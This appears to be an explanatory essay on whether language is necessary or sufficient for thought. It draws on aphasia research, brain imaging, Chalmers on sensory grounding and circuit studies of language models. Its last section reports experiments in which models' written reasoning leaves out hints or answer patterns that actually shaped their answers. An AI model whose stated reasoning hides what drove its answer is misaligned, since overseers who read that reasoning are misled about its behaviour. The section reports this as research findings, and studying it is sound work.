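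One might also argue from radical interpretation that a machine has thoughts if an interpreter can make sense of what it says. But Davidson's interpreter needs to know which sentences the speaker holds true, and a model's output is not enough to show this, since the model will produce the opposite sentence if a story requires it. Interpretationists like Dennett can avoid this problem, but on their view language has no special importance, and a chess computer could pass the same sort of test without producing a word.

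Davidson's remarks about error suggest a more promising argument. He says that linguistic communication is enough to show that a creature understands the difference between what it believes and what is true. If a machine outputs that it was wrong about the barrier because a lorry blocked its view, it seems to have the understanding Davidson demanded. However, he was talking about communication in which each party understands the other, and whether the machine understands us is in dispute. An admission of error is also weak evidence for much the same reason as an apology, since a model can learn from text when people make them. This objection does not apply to Wynn's infants, who could not have learned from text to look longer at the single toy.

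An agent's behaviour after a mistake is better evidence than what it outputs about the mistake. Suppose an agent plans its work on the assumption that a program runs correctly, then sees the program fail. It tries again, looks for the cause, changes the plan and corrects the notes it had based on the assumption. Arthur does something close to this with the metal. Anyone who thinks that Arthur's behaviour shows surprise, and therefore beliefs, should either say the same of the agent or explain how the cases differ. One possible difference is that the agent's developers may have trained it on many examples of people dealing with failures, whereas Arthur had nobody to copy. But Arthur has no language, so if the comparison supports the view that the agent thinks, the way the agent deals with the failure matters much more than its fluency.

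Finally, someone might argue from experience that fluency goes with thought, since every fluent speaker anyone had met before language models could think. We rely on this whenever we read a letter from a stranger. But those speakers all had human brains and bodies and had grown up among other people, so their example doesn't show that fluency by itself goes with thought. The argument would be stronger if speaking and thinking depended on the same abilities in people, and weaker if people could have one without the other.

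## Evidence from brains and language models on language and thought

A severe stroke can take away nearly all of a person's language and leave her able to play chess. Doctors call the loss of language *aphasia*. People with its most severe form, *global aphasia*, can produce and understand a few words at most. Researchers use cases like these to test whether human thought depends on language, and other cases to test whether fluent speech guarantees good reasoning.

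### Reasoning after the loss of language

In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues tested three men with extensive damage to the left half of the brain. The men had such trouble with grammar that they couldn't reliably tell "The man chased the dog" from "The dog chased the man". Yet they could add, subtract, multiply and divide. They treated 59 − 13 and 13 − 59 as different problems, and they could work out expressions with brackets. Order and grouping matter in these problems much as they do in sentences, so the men could handle this kind of structure without the grammar they had lost.

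Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson (2024), in *Language is primarily a tool for communication rather than thought*, review many such cases. Some people with severe aphasia can still reason logically, work out causes, find their way around and understand what someone else believes. Researchers checked that these people had lost words and grammar, not just the ability to speak or hear clearly. Other people with aphasia reason badly. Fedorenko and colleagues say we should expect this, because the areas that support language lie close to areas that support reasoning, and a stroke can damage both.

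These patients are a problem for Davidson's claim that all thought requires language. He could require only that a thinker has had a language at some time, which would fit his emphasis on history. Studies of adults with aphasia can't test that weaker claim, because these adults learned to speak as children.

Some deaf children provide a closer test of Davidson's thesis that thought requires language. Their hearing parents don't know a sign language, so the children may spend years with little or no exposure to any language. According to Fedorenko and colleagues, they can still learn mathematics, reason about relations between things and follow chains of causes, though some kinds of reasoning develop late. But many of these children invent gestures, known as homesign, to use with their families. A follower of Davidson could count homesign as a language, though that would make the thesis much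 less demanding.

The opposite pattern, impaired thought with intact language, is more relevant to AI systems that use language. People with Williams syndrome, a genetic disorder, have some degree of intellectual disability but nearly typical language. Schizophrenia and some brain injuries can disrupt reasoning and leave language intact. Fedorenko and colleagues conclude that language is not sufficient for thought.

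That conclusion is stronger than their evidence, which shows that fluency is a poor guide to how well someone reasons, but not that something could be fluent without thinking. A woman with Williams syndrome who finds arithmetic hard still has beliefs about her family and her breakfast, and none of these conditions produces someone who talks fluently and has no thoughts at all.

### What brain scans separate

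Brain imaging lets researchers study the same question in healthy people. The usual method uses *functional MRI*, which tracks brain activity through changes in blood flow:

1. A volunteer in the scanner reads sentences, and then reads strings of invented words such as "blunker".
2. The researchers mark the areas of her brain that respond more to the sentences. They do this separately for each volunteer, since the exact places differ from person to person.
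3. She then does something else, such as arithmetic, and the researchers check whether the marked areas respond.

The marked areas form the *language network*, which is mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. It responds to speech, writing and signing, and is active when people either understand or produce sentences. Fedorenko and colleagues report that it is largely inactive during arithmetic, formal logic, reading computer code and thinking about other people's minds. Most of those tasks engage a separate *multiple demand network*, which responds to many kinds of hard problem, while thinking about minds engages a third network.

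In 2009 Martin Monti and colleagues tested logic separately from language, using problems written in words. They asked volunteers whether one sentence followed from another. In some pairs the answer depended on words like "if", "or" and "not". In others it depended on grammar, as when "The clerk gave the form to the driver" becomes "The driver was given the form by the clerk". The researchers compared brain activity during each kind of inference with activity when volunteers only checked whether the same sentences were well formed. Grammatical inferences increased activity in language areas, while logical inferences increased it in other areas.

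A brain scan can't show that an area is unnecessary for a task, because the area might contribute too little for the scanner to detect. The aphasia cases are stronger evidence that reasoning doesn't require the language areas, since those patients can reason despite severe damage to them. Studies of damage outside the language areas also suggest that reasoning relies on other parts of the brain. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, cite studies in which patients with more damage to the multiple demand network scored lower on tests of general problem solving.

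Murphy and Woolnough think this picture relies too much on functional MRI, and other neuroscientists doubt that we can separate language from its uses so neatly. Still, studies of aphasia and brain imaging studies have different weaknesses and largely agree, which makes it hard to maintain that adults reason with the same processes they use to understand sentences.

### Formal and functional competence

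Mahowald and colleagues apply the finding to language models. *Formal linguistic competence* is getting the form of a language right. An English speaker knows that "blick" could be an English word and "bnick" could not. She also knows that "a days" is wrong although "a beautiful five days in New York" is fine. *Functional linguistic competence* is being able to use language in the world, which takes abilities that are not specific to language:

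- formal reasoning, such as logic and mathematics;
- knowledge of facts and common sense;
- keeping track of a situation as a story or conversation develops;
- understanding other people.

They warn against assuming that whatever is good at language is also good at thinking, or that a model that reasons badly must be a bad model of language. They judged that models had nearly mastered the form of English by 2023, but that their functional abilities were uneven and often required special training. That assessment is out of date, but the distinction between formal and functional abilities doesn't depend on it.

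Some critics of AI draw a more drastic conclusion from the brain research. According to Futurism, Benjamin Riley, founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance, argues that language isn't the same as intelligence, so language models are fundamentally incapable of intelligence.

Brain research shows which parts of an adult brain are at work during a task, so it can't settle what a person could learn from text, still less what a neural network could. Suppose a woman learns chess entirely from a book. A scan of her brain during a game might show no activity in the language network, even though everything she knows about chess came to her through language. Mahowald and colleagues themselves point out that people can put much of their scientific and everyday knowledge into words, so a model can learn it from words even if the knowledge isn't linguistic in itself.

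A network might also develop separate mechanisms for grammar and reasoning. In *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) looked for such a separation by finding *circuits*, small parts of a network that are enough to perform a task. To test a suspected circuit for grammatical number, a researcher records the model's activity for "The key on the cabinet". She then runs "The keys on the cabinet", but replaces all activity outside the circuit with the recorded activity. If the model still gives "are" a higher probability than "is", the circuit alone is enough for the task.

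Hanna and colleagues compared the circuits that five language models use for five formal tasks and five functional ones. The formal circuits shared few parts with the functional circuits, as expected if models are organised like brains. But the formal circuits also shared few parts with one another, so there was no sign of a single language network. When the researchers used the circuit for one task to perform another, it did better on tasks of the same kind than on tasks of the other kind. So the separation is partial at best. Even a complete separation would not show that the reasoning came from somewhere other than text, since the same training can produce both kinds of circuit.

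### How much of human intelligence comes from language

One argument that language is a source of intelligence is that people learn abstractions from it that they would otherwise have to discover themselves. Hardly anyone could invent number words, for example, but most children learn them easily. Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten (2026) argue in *How Important Is Language for Human-Like Intelligence?* that every language contains thousands of such abstractions, which many people have worked out over generations.

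Their evidence comes from people who lack some language and from experiments that change how much help language gives:

- Adults who have no number words struggle to represent exact quantities, even if they live among people who count.
- Some people with aphasia do poorly on reasoning tests that supposedly don't involve words. They may also have trouble picking out one respect in which things are alike, such as the colour that cherries and bricks share.
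- Deaf children who have had no conventional sign language struggle with spatial reasoning and with understanding what others think.
- People learn to sort things into categories more easily if the categories have names, and they find it harder to learn rules when something interferes with their use of language.

Much of this is compatible with the research on aphasia. Varley's three patients could calculate, but they had learned number words as boys. Perhaps language helps people acquire the idea of exact number, and they can then use the idea without language. The same could be true of understanding other minds. Lupyan and colleagues note that aphasia in adults does little harm to this ability, although growing up without a language does. Their explanation is that we find out what other people think mainly because they tell us.

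Fedorenko and colleagues are more sceptical about development, and reply that children's language areas are already separate from their reasoning areas by about age four. But four-year-olds have been hearing language for years, so this doesn't settle the matter. Their point about numbers is stronger. The numeral "9" serves the same purpose as the word "nine", and mathematical symbols don't engage the language network, so some of the benefit that Lupyan and colleagues attribute to language may come from having symbols of any kind.

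In *Language Is a “Quite Useless” Tool*, the linguist Jeffrey Watumull objects to the communication view on different grounds. He argues that language creates thoughts and that people use it primarily to communicate with themselves. Fedorenko and colleagues had argued against views of this kind on the grounds that most words are ambiguous, while thoughts don't seem to be. Ambiguity is useful in conversation because it lets short words have several meanings, and listeners can usually tell which is meant. But when Sita thinks that a bat is stuck in the window, she knows whether she means the animal or the cricket bat. This is a good reason to deny that her thought is just the English sentence, but not to deny that learning English helped her to have such thoughts.

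Lupyan and colleagues extend their case to AI. They think a network trained to predict text learns a compressed model of the world as humans see it. To test whether language is special, they propose training some networks on language and others only on material without language, then comparing them on wordless versions of the same tasks. They predict that the networks trained without language could match the intelligence of other animals but would struggle with analogies and with understanding minds.

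The evidence about people supports the claim that language improves the thinking of a creature that can already think. A child who learns number words can already see, remember, want things and be surprised. A neural network begins its training with none of those abilities, so the human evidence can't show that language would be enough to give it thoughts.

### Whether a thinker needs senses

Many people suspect that text-trained networks fall short because they lack perception. In 2022 the philosopher Jacob Browning and the AI researcher Yann LeCun wrote that such models have no lasting world to sense, so their knowledge "begins and ends with more words". The objection gets some support from how little information language carries. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* cites estimates that speech conveys about 39 bits per second in each of 17 languages, while the senses take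 in about a billion.

Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, sets out one version of the argument:

1. Language models lack senses.
2. Genuine thought requires senses.
3. So language models lack genuine thought.

Chalmers mainly attacks the second premise. He asks whether any possible being could think without ever having sensed anything. The idea that people can't has a long history, and he thinks it may well be true of people as they are. Someone born with no senses at all, not even a sense of her own body, would probably never learn to think. But Aquinas, who held that human thought begins with the senses, also believed that angels think without them.

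In the eleventh century, Avicenna imagined someone close to such a being, a man who comes into existence fully formed, floating in still air, with his eyes covered and his limbs apart so that they don't touch. Avicenna held that the man would still affirm that he exists. The man has senses, although he isn't using them, so Chalmers imagines an AI system with no inputs at all. It judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. Chalmers calls such a being a *pure thinker*.

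We seem able to conceive of a pure thinker without contradiction, and Chalmers takes this as a reason to believe that one is possible unless something defeats the inference. For example, the inference would fail if every concept had to consist partly of sensory experience, which is plausible for the concept of red but much less so for the concept of two. It would also fail if every thought depended on connections with the thinker's surroundings. Chalmers accepts this for some thoughts, such as thoughts about water, but sees no good argument that it holds for all.

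A pure thinker could have thoughts about logic, causes, numbers and itself. It could even wonder whether another thinker exists. But Chalmers allows that its thinking would have serious limits:

- It could not fully grasp sensory concepts such as *red*, *loud* and *painful*.
- It would probably lack a full grasp of bodily actions such as dancing.
- It could understand space as a mathematical structure, but not as something it had perceived.
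- It could not think of a particular thing by perceiving it, as the commuter does when she thinks *that barrier is down*.
- It arguably could not think of Barack Obama or water as such, but only of whatever fits a certain description.

Using language would remove some of these limits. A being that read and wrote text, but had no other senses, could learn about Obama from what people told it, as most people have. It could come to think about the commuter's bridge in the same way, and learn that it is closed. It would still have only a partial grasp of red, like someone in a black and white room who has read everything about colour but never seen any.

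This argument is weakest where it infers that such a thinker is possible because we can conceive of one. When we imagine the isolated system, we describe it as *judging* that one plus one is two. Davidson would ask what makes its states judgements about numbers, and imagining that they are does not answer him. Chalmers admits that his case is far from conclusive, but it puts the burden of proof on his opponents. They need a reason to think that all thoughts require senses, and the reasons they have given mostly apply only to some thoughts.

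He concludes only that a lack of senses doesn't rule out thought in language models. This leaves much of Browning and LeCun's complaint unanswered, because they also claimed that the models' common sense is shallow. A system could be capable of thought and still have a poor understanding of how cups fall and doors open.

### What strong performance says about language

According to Millière and Buckner, leading language models have matched or exceeded human performance on benchmarks in advanced mathematics, graduate-level science and computer programming. These results suggest that a system might learn to reason from text. Sceptics reply that a model may succeed by *interpolation*, which means handling new problems similar to its training examples, and fail at problems that are very different. Some benchmark questions have also turned up in training data. A high score is therefore evidence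 of ability, but to judge whether the model reasoned, we need to know how it got the score.

A model that reasons very well would not show that *language* is enough for reasoning, because hardly any leading model learns from language alone. Training data also includes vast amounts of computer code, in which a small mistake can make a whole program fail. Post-training adds people's rankings of answers and feedback from checking results, and many models also learn from images. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes how most multimodal systems turn even sound and robot actions into tokens for a network built for language. When such a system proves a theorem, nobody can say how much of that ability came from ordinary prose.

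Studies that control what a model learns from are more informative. In the BabyLM competition, researchers train models on no more than 10 million or 100 million words, the latter being roughly what a child might hear by the age of ten. Mahowald and colleagues report that one of these models chose the grammatical sentence in 86 per cent of pairs on a standard test, compared with 89 per cent for people. This is good evidence that a model can learn the form of English from a modest amount of text, but the test doesn't measure functional competence.

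Researchers have tested how much information about colours and other sensory qualities language models can get from text alone. People judge orange to be more like red than like blue, and such judgements can be used to arrange colours so that similar ones are close together. In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared this arrangement with the way language models represent colour words and found a substantial match. In 2024, Raja Marjieh and colleagues asked GPT models to rate how similar two colours, musical pitches or tastes are, and the ratings correlated with people's. They also found that training on images as well as text did not necessarily improve the ratings for colours.

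OpenAI tested one version of GPT-4 trained only on text and another trained on images as well. Chalmers notes that the two got equal or very similar results on most standardised exams, such as those for law. He expects that images would give a powerful enough model no advantage on questions in words over a model that received the same information as text.

These results count against the view that models need senses to learn how perceptible things are related. They don't show that a text-trained model has the concept of red, since it could learn the whole arrangement of colours without knowing what any of them looks like. They don't show what language alone can teach either, because sighted people wrote the text, drawing partly on what they saw. People born blind also learn a good deal about colour from what others say, and nobody concludes that they lack beliefs about it.

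It is also unclear what separates a model that processes images from one that processes only text. An image reaches a network as a string of numbers, and someone could type the same numbers out as text. People handle pictures and sentences very differently, but a language model may handle them in much the same way. Chalmers is tentatively inclined to say that a text-only model that processes an image in this form well enough is, in a way, sensing. If he is right, it will be hard to find a model that is both capable and clearly without senses.

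### Whether written steps do the reasoning

Lupyan and colleagues liken the steps a model writes before answering to inner speech, and point out that writing them improves performance on many tasks, though not all. If the model reasons through these steps, it resembles the popular picture of a person thinking in words, but the steps may only accompany an answer it would have reached anyway.

Writing out intermediate steps might help a language model because its network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can work out before it produces the next token. Once the model writes down a result, that result becomes part of its input, and the model can build on it. For example, a model multiplying 47 by 86 might write that 47 × 80 is 3,760 and 47 × 6 is 282, then add them to get 4,042. To test whether it used these steps, a researcher could change 3,760 to 3,860 and let the model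 continue. If it now answers 4,142, it relied on the written step. If it still answers 4,042, it got the answer in some other way or noticed the mistake.

In 2023 Tamera Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic tested how much language models' answers depend on the reasoning they write out first. They cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes into it, reworded it, or replaced it with a row of dots. Changing the steps often changed the answer on some tasks and hardly ever did on others. The dots didn't improve accuracy, so the benefit of written reasoning didn't come just from having more tokens to process. Rewording the steps didn't reduce accuracy, which suggests that their meaning mattered more than their exact wording. On most of the tasks, larger models depended less on the steps than smaller ones, presumably because they could do more of the reasoning without writing it out.

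A model can also be influenced by something that it leaves out of its written reasoning. Miles Turpin and colleagues showed this in 2023 by giving models a series of multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then tended to choose A for new questions, even when it was wrong. Their written reasoning supported A with arguments about the subject and did not mention the pattern. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic ran a similar test on models trained to reason at length, adding hints about the answer to the questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about 25 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent for DeepSeek's R1.

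These findings are compatible, because a written step can affect the answer even when the text omits something else that affected it. Similarly, a shopper may give sensible reasons for choosing a jar without realising that she picked it because it was at eye level. So written steps are often part of a model's reasoning, especially on problems too long for the network to solve at once, but they are not a full record of it. All three experiments used models that developers have since replaced, and newer ones may differ in how much the written steps affect the answer and how much they leave out.

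It is less clear that the steps help because they are language. In 2024 Jacob Pfau and colleagues trained a small network to use a row of dots in place of steps to solve certain problems that it could not solve by answering immediately. This took special training, which may be why dots did not help the models that Lanham tested. In the same year Shibo Hao and colleagues trained a model to feed its internal activity straight back into itself instead of turning it into words. It did worse than a model with written steps on school mathematics, but better on a planning problem in which it had to keep several possible routes open. Internal activity can represent several routes at once, whereas a word commits the model to one at a time.
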